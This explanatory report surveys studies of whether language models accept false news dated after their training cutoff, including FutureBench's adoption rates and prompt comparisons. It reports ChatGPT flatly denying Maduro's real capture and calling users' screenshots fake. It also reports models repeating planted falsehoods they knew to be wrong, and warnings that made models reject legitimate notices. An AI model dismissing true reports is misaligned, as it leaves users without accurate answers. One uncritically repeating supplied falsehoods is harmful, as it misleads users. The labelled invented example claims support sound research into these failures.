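# False claims presented as recent news, and whether language models accept them

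## What the cutoff leaves a model unable to check

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets its knowledge of the world from text that its developer gathers before release. The model's training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing about the world. The model has no information about later elections, deaths and court rulings, but people keep asking about them for as long as it stays in service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company released that model on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026 and will not retire it before September 2027, when its training data will be at least fourteen months out of date.

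A false report about 2019 may contradict something the model learned about that year. If a liar dates the false claim after the cutoff instead, the model has probably never read anything that contradicts it, and it has good reason to expect that the world has changed. Experiments are needed to test whether models accept false claims more often when they are dated this way. The results would matter for any deference rule, meaning any instruction or trained habit that makes a model give way to what it is told about events after its cutoff.

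### Why the cutoff is blurred

Developers usually state the cutoff as a single month, but the month depends on how they define the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. Such gaps probably exist because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data always has less about the last months before collection ends.

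In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to find models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. Each tested model had to answer every question or indicate that it lacked the information. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference, and an algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

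Many models' scores fall at more than one date. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more selective batch, but they could not confirm this. OpenAI declares a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores fall in September 2023, and it gives September 2021 when prompted for its cutoff.

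Refusals also make it harder to tell what a model learned in training, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and such a model may decline a question that its training data would have let it answer. The date of an event is therefore a poor guide to whether a given model learned about it. It is safer for an experimenter to ask the model each question first, without supplying any text. The questions it can answer this way show what it learned in training.

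### How later news reaches a model

Within a conversation, a model can take account of events after its cutoff if someone gives it text about them. The user can type a claim or paste in an article. The software around the model can fetch documents from the web or an archive and add them to the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval. The developer can also write a system prompt, which gives background and instructions before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in its own apps as a source of up-to-date information, such as which models and products the company currently sells. An early example, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024), gave the model the current date and its knowledge cutoff, August 2023.

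Text from any of these routes can be false. Chatbots also do not search for every question, because live search costs money and takes time. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that chatbot companies rely on automated routing to decide when to search, and that they do not disclose how the routing works.

A model that distrusts the news can reject true reports, as ChatGPT did on January 3, 2026, the day United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours after the capture, Wired asked four chatbots why it had happened. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), Claude and Gemini answered correctly, while ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen." Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) cites users who reported that ChatGPT called even their screenshots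 of the news fake. When CJR repeated Wired's question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

Not having read about an event after its cutoff doesn't tell a model whether the event happened, so the model is right to be somewhat open to claims that something has changed. Some suspicion was also warranted when Maduro was captured in Venezuela. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found that many of the images of the arrest circulating at the time were AI-generated, although the arrest was real.

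### Invented updates

A post-cutoff claim is any claim, true or false, about something dated after a model's training cutoff. An invented update is a false one, presented as a new event or as a change to something the model knows. Four kinds are common, and every example here is made up:

- An appointment: "The World Health Organization has chosen Marta Quintela, a Portuguese epidemiologist, as its next director-general." (Invented.)
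- A death: "The novelist Edwin Harrow died at his home in Cork on Tuesday, aged 81." (Invented.)
- A policy reversal: "The European Union has dropped its rule that new phones must charge through a USB-C port." (Invented.)
- A retraction: "A cardiology journal has withdrawn the 2019 trial behind the standard dose of a common blood thinner." (Invented.)

None of these claims contradicts what a model learned in training. The European Union did adopt a rule on chargers, and a false report that the rule has been reversed fits a model's memory of it as well as a true report would. Accurate old knowledge can even make the story seem more coherent, because it confirms that there was a rule to reverse.

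False claims about the past are different because the model may already know the right answer. In *FutureBench*, a test of how models handle passages that conflict with what they know, Lai and Huang (2026) ask whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to run the US health department, and supply a passage that names Julian Castro. Without the passage, OpenAI's o4-mini gives the correct name, so it has knowledge it could check the passage against, whether or not it does so.

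How often a model lacks the knowledge to check a claim depends heavily on the period. Lai and Huang asked six models 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, all later than the cutoffs they used for those models, and unaided accuracy ranged from 1.3% to 10.0%. On their questions about January 2020 to April 2024, which five models answered, unaided accuracy ranged from about 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to about 78% for GPT-5.1. The models therefore knew almost nothing about events after the cutoff, but gaps were also common before it, even for a period that DeepSeek-V3's training data covered.

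A model that lacks the specific fact may still have some grounds for judging a claim. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, a 2026 study of how people and models judge false claims, includes a check of this.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) records a model's verdicts on 800 AI-generated false claims about eight events it reported not knowing about, along with the basis it named for each verdict. The model named no reliable basis for between 55% and 63% of the claims about each of four events, including the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy stories about the Forum are older than the cutoff, and a model needs no news from 2024 to reject a claim that the Forum implants microchips. These figures rest on the model's own account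 of its reasons, which may be wrong. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it suggests that mundane false updates, such as the appointment of a new director-general, are harder to check because general knowledge doesn't rule them out.

### Three explanations for acceptance

Suppose a model reads an invented update and repeats it as fact. There are at least three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

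A model might accept a false claim presented as recent news for three reasons. The first is that the model is more likely to accept a claim because it is new or because it is presented as a correction to older information. The second is that the model has no information that contradicts the claim. If so, the date matters only because the model usually lacks information about recent events, and it would accept an obscure falsehood about 2015 just as readily. The third is that the model repeats whatever text it is given, even when its own knowledge contradicts that text.

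To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the date and the model's knowledge separately. The table shows how often a model would be expected to accept a false claim if only one of the explanations applied.

| Explanation | Older event, model knows the answer | Older event, model does not know | Post-cutoff event, model does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent date persuades | Low | Low | High |
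| The model has nothing to set against the claim | Low | High | High |
| The model repeats whatever it is given | High | High | High |

The last column is the same in every row, so an experiment that uses only invented updates and finds that models accept most of them cannot distinguish between the three explanations. That requires the other two columns. High acceptance of claims that the model can be shown to know are false is evidence for repetition. A jump in acceptance from the first column to the second is evidence for ignorance, and a jump from the second to the third is evidence for the date.

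Real results will be mixtures, and old and new events are harder to compare than the table implies. Lai and Huang caution that their earlier and later questions differ in topic and difficulty as well as date. A better test of the date's effect is to take one claim the model cannot check, change only the date or the wording that marks it as new, and count how many answers change.

The right rule for when a model should defer to claims about recent events depends on why it accepts false ones. If the cause is the recent date, a developer could tell the model to give dates less weight. If the cause is missing knowledge, the model needs better outside evidence. If the cause is repetition, an instruction about recent events addresses only a small part of the problem.

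### Measuring acceptance

Lai and Huang sort each answer into one of four groups: the planted false answer, the correct answer, an abstention, or some other error. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. False-answer adoption is the share of cases in which a model gives the planted false answer when given a passage that asserts it. True-passage accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives the correct answer when given a passage that supports it. A model can score well on true-passage accuracy for older events without using the passage, since it may have learned the answer in training, but this is rarely possible for events after the cutoff.

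Discrimination is how much more often a model accepts true claims than false ones of the same kind. If it accepts a share *t* of the true claims and a share *f* of the false ones, its discrimination is *t* − *f*. For example, three imaginary models might each read ten true reports of recent appointments and ten false ones.

| Imaginary model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discrimination |
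|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 points |
| B | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 points |
| C | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 points |

Model A accepts 90% of invented appointments and 90% of real ones, so it has no special weakness for false news. Testers would call it gullible or excellent depending on whether they used only false reports or only true ones. Model C adopts false answers least often of the three, but it is the least useful because it rejects real news at the same rate as false news, and it is the most likely to deny that Maduro was captured.

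Model B's result is preferable, but a model cannot achieve it through caution alone. Lai and Huang match their true and false passages in length, write them all in a common news style and attach no sources. This sensibly keeps surface clues out of the experiment, but it also means that a model with no knowledge of the event has almost no way to tell a true passage from a false one. If it abstains more often, it will give fewer false answers but also fewer true ones. To do better, it needs more evidence, such as a named source whose record it can weigh or corroboration from independent sources.

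## False reports of events before and after the cutoff

Lai and Huang built FutureBench to test models on false reports about events before and after the models' cutoffs. It has 1,827 questions about earlier events and 1,802 about later ones. When a passage asserted a false answer, GPT-5.1 adopted it 42.7% of the time for events before the cutoff and 92.0% of the time for events after it. Missing knowledge accounts for about two thirds of the increase, and the rest is harder to explain.

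### The questions and the passages

The questions come from *TiEBe*, an earlier test of what models remember about the news. To build it, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected notable events from Wikipedia's pages on individual years. They then had DeepSeek-V3 write questions and answers from the news articles those pages cite, and told it to avoid facts that keep changing, such as a current death toll.

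Lai and Huang had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each of the English questions. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage states a planted wrong one, and the insufficient passage leaves the question open. An automated check rejected any false passage that omitted the planted answer or contained the correct one.

The older group includes the question about Joe Biden's health secretary. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the planted claim is that Julian Castro was nominated. Someone might invent a similar appointment as current news, but this one is dated within the period that the models' training data cover.

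Lai and Huang first asked each question without a passage. They counted it as known to a model if the model answered correctly, and as unknown if it answered wrongly or abstained. They then repeated the question with each passage in turn. In their baseline prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, mentioned that the passage might be incorrect, and asked for the answer the model believed if the two conflicted. A model that repeated a falsehood under this prompt had therefore not been told to trust the passage.

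The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini; DeepSeek-V3; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick; and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their stated cutoffs run from June to October 2024. Lai and Huang tested Claude 3.7 only on the newer questions because it was unavailable when they ran the older ones.

### Acceptance on either side of the cutoff

The table gives percentages under the baseline prompt, and discrimination in percentage points.

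| Model | False-answer adoption, before | False-answer adoption, after | True-passage accuracy, before | True-passage accuracy, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 49.6 | −5.1 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 51.9 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 | −2.5 | −10.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 2.1 | −6.8 |
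| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 94.1 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 2.1 | −7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no data | 71.6 | no data | 71.6 | no data | 0.0 |

All five models that answered questions about events both before and after the cutoff adopted more false answers about the later events. GPT-5.1 changed most. It was far more likely to accept a true report than a false one for older events, but this difference disappeared for newer events.

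GPT-5.1's advantage on older events came from memory. It could answer most of the older questions unaided, so it could often reject a false passage and could often have answered correctly without a true one. It had almost no memory of newer events.

The negative figures don't show that models prefer falsehoods, because the true and false passages were written differently. Gemini wrote the false passages to assert a specific answer, while the true passages had to support an answer that DeepSeek-V3 had drawn from a news article. If some true passages state their answers less plainly, that alone could produce a gap of several points.

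DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini could hardly tell true from false even for events before the cutoff. They adopted about 80% of the planted answers about those events, so the rate could not rise much for later ones. Testing only these three models would therefore make the effect of the cutoff look modest.

GPT-5.1 could often detect that it lacked an answer about a newer event, but it still accepted a false one from a single unsourced passage. When given insufficient passages, which left the question open, it abstained on 59.7% of questions about newer events, compared with 5.3% for older ones. It also adopted 92.0% of the planted answers about newer events when a passage asserted them, so it must have done both on at least half of the newer questions.

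A separate experiment found a similar rise with false claims that people had spread online. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) gave models questions that assume such claims are true, like the one in the title. Most models accepted and built on the claims in more than 70% of cases when the claims had first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' cutoffs. The rate was significantly lower for claims from before 2024. Few responses to the newer claims suggested checking them.

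Guo and colleagues supplied no passage, so a user's assumption can have the same effect as a false article. Their comparison of newer and older claims is limited because the two sets contain different claims and the models date from 2025 or earlier. It also includes no true recent claims, so it cannot measure how well models tell true recent claims from false ones.

### How much missing knowledge explains

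FutureBench's known and unknown questions help separate the effect of the date from missing knowledge and plain repetition. The next table shows how often each model adopted the planted answers about older events at baseline, split by whether it knew the answer.

| Model | Older event, known | Older event, unknown | Post-cutoff event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 80.5% |
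| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |

Every model accepted falsehoods more often when it didn't know about the event, with the difference ranging from about 20 points for GPT-4.1 Mini to 43 for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 Mini accepted falsehoods about older events they didn't know roughly as often as falsehoods about events after the cutoff, so the date itself made almost no difference for these models. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the recent ones slightly less often.

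The same three models also repeated many false claims that they knew enough to reject. GPT-4.1 Mini gave the planted answer to 74.1% of the older questions that it could answer correctly on its own, even though it was instructed to give the answer it believed.

Guo and colleagues found signs of both problems in their data. They asked models directly whether each claim was true and measured how uncertain the answers were. In the three models they analysed this way, greater uncertainty correlated with worse handling of the false assumption (rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.55). Llama 3.1 70B judged 81.8% of claims correctly when asked directly, but still reinforced the false assumption in 57% of its responses.

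The results for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini are harder to explain. If GPT-5.1 had known none of the older answers and had adopted falsehoods about all of them at the rate it did for the unknown ones, its adoption would have risen from 42.7% to 76.4%, about two thirds of the way to its post-cutoff rate of 92.0%. The same calculation for o4-mini covers less than half the gap. o4-mini could also answer 10.0% of the post-cutoff questions unaided, so its adoption on the ones it didn't know was probably higher than its overall post-cutoff rate of 80.5%, which would make the unexplained part larger.

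The remainder could be an effect of the date, if these models expect change and so accept reports of it more readily. It could also come from the experiment's rough definition of an unknown question. A model that fails to name Biden's nominee might still remember enough to doubt that it was Castro. A model might also stick to a mistaken belief about an older event, and its answer would then count as another kind of error, not as adoption. Models have less of this partial or mistaken knowledge about events after their cutoff. The experiment also sorts questions by a single unaided answer to each, so some known questions may have ended up in the unknown group.

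### What the prompts changed

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt they call Verify. It told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to use the passage as the main basis for its answer, and to abstain if the passage failed the check. For older events, Verify made all five models worse. False-answer adoption rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini had answered Becerra even after reading the passage about Castro, but it switched to Castro with Verify.

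A fluent false report can pass the Verify prompt's check for relevance and consistency, after which the model is instructed to prefer the report over its own memory. To separate the effect of the check from that of the preference, Lai and Huang used the 902 most recent questions, from December 2025 to April 2026. Telling o4-mini to prefer the passage, without asking it to check, raised its adoption of false claims from 82.3% to 97.3%. Under Verify, the rate was 95.6%. The other four models in this comparison also adopted more false claims when told to prefer the passage, and fewer under Verify than under that instruction alone. The check probably helped a little, although the prompts also differ in other wording.

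Across all the post-cutoff questions, Verify had mixed effects on adoption. Claude 3.7's adoption rate fell from 71.6% to 60.9%, but of the 247 responses that stopped giving the planted answer, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct answers. With true passages, its accuracy fell even more, from 71.6% to 56.0%, as 290 previously correct answers became abstentions.

Adoption of falsehoods also fell with Verify for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, by 12.0 and 4.4 points, and their accuracy on true passages fell by about 19 points each. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini adopted about as many falsehoods with Verify as without it, but answered fewer questions correctly from true passages. For o4-mini, adoption rose from 80.5% to 94.2%. In all six models, discrimination on post-cutoff events was lower with Verify than without it.

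The Verify results also bear on the part of the rise that missing knowledge didn't explain. Adding Lai and Huang's reported changes to the baseline rates puts adoption under Verify for unknown older questions at about 90% for GPT-5.1 and 95% for o4-mini, compared with 91.2% and 94.2% for post-cutoff events. The gap between unknown older events and recent ones had almost vanished, as one would expect if it came from partial knowledge that the baseline prompt let the models use and Verify discouraged them from using. This isn't decisive, because rates so close to 100% leave little room for the date to make a difference. Llama 4 Maverick was further from that limit on recent events, and it adopted fewer falsehoods about them (76.9%) than about unknown older events (about 92%).

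A more direct warning worked well for older events. Lai and Huang told the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. Adoption fell in all five models, while accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. GPT-5.1 had answered 552 older questions correctly under the baseline prompt but falsely under Verify. With the warning, it answered 546 of them correctly.

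The warning helped much less with events the model had never read about. On the 902 most recent questions, it lowered o4-mini's adoption rate only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. The warning included an instruction to trust its own knowledge, but o4-mini had little knowledge of these events, and the prompt's only advice for topics a model knew nothing about was to use the passage "cautiously". Asking o4-mini to weigh the passage against its knowledge, without mentioning deception, lowered the rate more, to 69.0%. But Lai and Huang didn't test that prompt with true passages, so o4-mini may have rejected just as many true reports. The same prompt barely changed GPT-5.1's rate, which went from 93.6% to 92.7%.

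Warnings can make newer models, too, less likely to act on legitimate notices. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on false notices from fictional organisations, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same organisation, and gave them simulated tools for acting on the notices. The models rated each notice's credibility before a user asked them to act on it. A warning about misinformation cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 89% to 48%, so the difference between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41. The warning worked better on an older model, Gemma 2 27B, where harmful actions fell from 72% to 52% and legitimate ones only from 99% to 92%.

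These models could sometimes use the content of a notice to judge it. When given no warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false notice that sought a payment or login details, but it acted on 48% of those that announced a new schedule, location or procedure. Requests for passwords resemble scams that the model has probably read about many times, whereas nothing in its training could reveal whether a fictional office had moved. Kanaan and colleagues acknowledge that the false notices of such changes depend on information the models did not have, and the same is true of most invented updates.

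### Limits of the comparison

FutureBench's passages have no named source, but a model that retrieves news from the web can often see which site published a story and whether other sites carry it. That might help the model reject an invented report, though a liar can also imitate a trusted outlet or post the same story in several places. FutureBench's adoption rates therefore measure how models treat text without a named source, and are a poor guide to how often a search tool would repeat a false story.

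Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no human checked its judgements. Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1, one of the models under test, judge a sample of 200 answers again. It agreed with Gemini on 92.0% of them, but on only 80% of those that Gemini had labelled as other errors. In a second check, on 6,314 answers from the prompt comparison, agreement was 99.4%. Mistakes on this scale could affect differences of a few points but are unlikely to explain the 49-point rise in GPT-5.1's adoption rate.

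The models are also old, and the newest, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose questions on psychology, economics and health that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without help, and supplied a document arguing for a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice version, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so least often.

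Only about a third of the responses in that test and two similar older ones mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's knowledge. So newer models still repeat falsehoods that they have the knowledge to reject. Luo and colleagues did not test events after the cutoff, where models would have less knowledge that could contradict a false report, so it is unknown whether the newest models are any better at telling true reports from false ones there.

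The most serious limit is that FutureBench's older and newer questions are about different events. The two groups differ in topic and difficulty, which could account for some of the gap between unknown older events and recent ones, and only a test that changes the date alone could rule that out. A smaller problem is that the date of an event is not always the date of the fact in question. One post-cutoff question asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Although its cutoff is June 2024, o4-mini gave the correct answer, October 14, 2025, unaided. Another question comes from an entry for April 2026 but asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Such questions are rare enough to leave the overall rates almost unchanged.

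## The same claim with a newer date or presented as a reversal

FutureBench could not show how much the date alone matters. Other researchers found that the date made a difference both when they put artificial dates on unchanged search results and when they added dates to questions about facts that models already know. The evidence on false claims is weaker. Two large tests put dates on falsehoods, but they used dates in the 2030s and reached opposite results.

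### A newer date on an unchanged passage

In many search tools, a fast program first picks out passages that share words with the query, and a language model then sorts them by relevance, which is called reranking. In listwise reranking, the model gets a batch of passages in one prompt and returns them in order. In pairwise reranking, it gets two passages and names the more relevant one.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested both methods on two public collections of queries and passages from 2021 and 2022. For the listwise test, each model first sorted 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The experimenters then added an artificial publication date to the start of each passage and changed nothing else. The passage in last place got January 1, 2025, the one above it got January 1, 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which got 1926.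 Each model then sorted the list again. A model that ranked passages only by how recent they were would have almost reversed the list.

No model did that, but all seven shifted the top of the list toward newer items. In the table, the two figures in a cell are for the 2021 and 2022 collections, and the last column comes from the pairwise test.

| Model | Top 10, years newer | Top 50, years newer | Pairwise preferences that flipped |
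|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 / 2.97 | 0.90 / 0.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 / 1.86 | 0.38 / 0.62 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 / 1.40 | 0.45 / 0.54 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 / 4.78 | 1.04 / 1.25 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 / 2.18 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.05 / 2.79 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 / 1.46 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 8.9% |

The top half of the list became 0.32 to 1.25 years newer on average, and the top ten became up to 4.78 years newer. A complete reversal would have made them 50 and 90 years newer, respectively, so the content of the passages still mattered far more than their dates. However, some passages moved a long way, including one that moved 95 places.

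Some of this shift may not come from a preference for new text. Because the oldest dates went to the top passages, the top ten started with the lowest average year possible, and any passage that replaced one of them made the group newer. The bottom ten could only become older, and they did. A model that sorted some passages differently on a second attempt would produce the same pattern. Fang and colleagues do not report a second sorting without dates, or one with the dates in the opposite order, so it is unclear how much of the shift is ordinary instability.

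The pairwise test is more convincing. Four models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The experimenters then dated the passage a model had preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. Llama 3 8B changed its answer for about a quarter of the pairs, and Qwen2.5 72B for about one in eleven. But adding any text at all might change a close choice. The study didn't test how often that happens, which it could have done by giving the newer date to the preferred passage.

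A model can rank a passage higher without believing it. The experimenters asked which passages were relevant and planted no false claims in them. For many queries, such as those about this year's tax rates, a newer passage is more useful. A choice of 2025 over 1980 is also weak evidence about the training cutoff, because a general preference for newer text would favor the later date even if both dates were before the cutoff.

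The result still matters for invented updates because a model that answers from search results may read only the passages near the top. A recent date could therefore help a false story reach the model, though the model might not accept it. Dates are also easy to change. Fang and colleagues note that website owners often reset a page's "last updated" date with trivial edits.

### How a date brings out a newer fact

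Dates also affect what models answer from memory. Training data cover many years, so they may include the names of both a company's former head and its current one. A model that gives the former head's name may still have learned the current one's.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested this with 8,746 real changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and sports coaches. They used four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the old name and the new one, once without a date and once with an opening such as "As of 2024" that gave a date when the newer person held the post.

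A change counted as not learned if the model gave the new name very little probability even with the date. Depending on the model, 28% to 66% of the changes counted as learned. Of those, 4% to 10% were conflict cases, in which the model preferred the old name without a date but the new name with one.

The experimenters then tried two other prompts on the conflict cases. Putting "In", a date and a colon before the question produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of them. Instructing the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%, perhaps partly because these models had no training in following instructions. The word "current" also doesn't specify a year, and a model can't reliably determine how much time has passed since its cutoff.

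Hossain and colleagues selected these cases because they responded to a date, so the 61–81% range doesn't show how often dates help in general. On average, adding a date had a modest effect, raising the probability of each word fragment in the new name by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.2. When the models could write freely instead of choosing between two names, they often didn't name anyone, and no prompt consistently produced the newer name.

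The study also shows that the date influences a model's choice of name through particular parts of the network. The experimenters copied the model's internal state at one layer from the dated question into the undated one. At the layer where this worked best, it changed the model's choice in 72% to 85% of cases. The undated question was otherwise the same, so the models had the newer name available but needed a cue to choose it.

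This sensitivity to dates is useful when the change is real. Every name in the test was correct for some period, and a model that ignored dates would often have named someone who had already left office. Similarly, when someone has taken office since the cutoff, a true report of the change has to override the name the model learned.

In this experiment, the date helped a model choose between two names it had already learned. With an invented update, the newer name comes only from the supplied text. Hossain and colleagues tested no false claims, so their experiment doesn't show that a date makes an invented replacement more convincing.

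### False claims dated in the 2030s

*ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier of the two tests that put dates on false claims. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its models date from 2024 or before. It took facts from the database Wikidata, replaced one item in each to make a false claim, and also made a version with a future date. For example, one fact is that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award. The false version gives her a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction, and the dated version has her receiving it on April 20, 2033. Llama 3 70B wrote a text in support of each version.

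Twelve models then read one of the false texts before each multiple-choice question, using only questions they could already answer correctly without help. Su and colleagues calculated how often each model kept its original answer, counting only cases in which it gave either that answer or the planted one. They report that every model kept its original answer less often when the false claim carried a date. Llama 2 70B, for example, kept it in 7.77% of these cases for dated claims and 9.45% for undated ones. The date made the claims slightly more persuasive to this model, but it gave the planted answer in more than 90% of these cases either way.

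A date in the question can also matter. In another test, the models read a correct text alongside a false one, and the experimenters added details to some questions, such as the year in the dated claim. Llama 3 70B kept its original answer in 67.5% of cases without these details and in 8.3% with them. These averages include other kinds of false claims, so they do not isolate the effect of the date. The change is also hard to call a mistake, because if someone asks which award Hathaway received in 2033, only the false text addresses the question.

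Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built a larger test, MisBench, in much the same way and got the opposite result. They showed twelve models false passages, asked whether each passage was misinformation, and checked whether each model knew the underlying fact. The table gives the percentage of false passages that six of the models identified as misinformation.

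| Model | Fact known, no date | Fact known, future date | Fact unknown, no date | Fact unknown, future date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.1 | 95.0 | 64.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.9 | 94.8 | 50.5 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 34.6 | 55.6 | 26.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 48.3 | 9.5 | 45.7 |

All twelve models identified the dated falsehoods more often. An appendix to the study says that dated misinformation had the greatest impact on the models, but the percentages it gives are detection rates, so they also show that the models identified more of it.

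Prior knowledge of the fact made much less difference than the date for most of these models, which suggests that their responses depended on the passages themselves. For example, a reader could doubt the dated passage about the designer Sebastian Deterding without knowing that he attended the University of Hamburg. It says that he enrolled at Stanford as an undergraduate in May 2039, but also that he was born in the late 20th century, and it describes his later career as if it had already happened.

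The test included no true passages, so the scores cannot measure how well a model distinguishes true passages from false ones. They do show that a date can make a false claim less credible, at least when the date is far in the future and the question invites suspicion.

Spotting a false passage is also different from refusing to use it. Peng and colleagues ran a multiple-choice test like the one in ConflictBank, with questions the models could answer correctly on their own. The prompt told the models to answer from their own knowledge. After one false passage, every model they tested this way still kept its correct answer less than 20% of the time, counting only cases where it gave either that answer or the planted one. Peng and colleagues describe the models as especially receptive to undated and ambiguous falsehoods on this test too, so the difference in task does not fully explain why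 their results disagree with those of Su and colleagues.

The disagreement may come from the texts. In both studies, Llama 3 70B wrote the dated and undated versions separately, so they differ in much more than the date. The undated Hathaway text is a news story with quotations, while the dated one reads like a chapter from a biography. The MisBench prompts specified a realistic future scenario for dated passages and fictional events and studies for undated ones. Either difference could affect how convincing a passage is.

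The choice of dates is a bigger problem. The years 2033 and 2039 were still in the future when the experimenters ran these tests, even if the passage described claims about them as history. An invented update usually has a date that has already passed by the time someone reads it, such as last Tuesday. A model could reject a story dated 2039 and still accept one dated last Tuesday.

### The re-dating experiment

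None of these four studies gives a model the same false claim with a date before its cutoff and again with a date after it, which is the experiment needed to tell whether recency itself persuades. The studies also don't test whether an invented retraction, guideline reversal or repeal is more convincing because it is presented as a change. Hossain and colleagues tested replacements of office-holders, but only real ones. Llama 3 70B identified 99.3% of the dated false claims about government in MisBench and 94.0% of the undated ones, but these passages have the same problems as the rest.

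The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Suppose a model's training cutoff is June 2025 and the test takes place in October 2026. The experimenter could write a false report that a journal had withdrawn a medical trial, then change only the date of the withdrawal, using March 2024 in one version and March 2026 in the other. The prompt would include the date of the test to make clear that both dates were in the past. Comparing these with an undated version would show whether either date changed the model's answer.

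Testing the effect of a reversal requires changing the wording while keeping the date fixed. One version of an invented report could state that Marta Quintela is the director-general of the World Health Organization, and another that she has replaced the previous director-general. Both contradict the name the model learned, but only the second explains why the model's knowledge might be out of date. If the model accepted the second version more often, the mention of a change would be contributing to its acceptance.

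A model should sometimes accept a claim more readily when it has a newer date, even if it gives no special weight to recent news. Suppose the claim is that a journal has withdrawn a famous trial, and the model's training data ends between March 2024 and March 2026. If the withdrawal had happened in March 2024, the training data would probably have covered it, so the model's failure to recall it is evidence that it didn't happen. That failure is no evidence against a withdrawal in March 2026, which would have come too late to be in the data.

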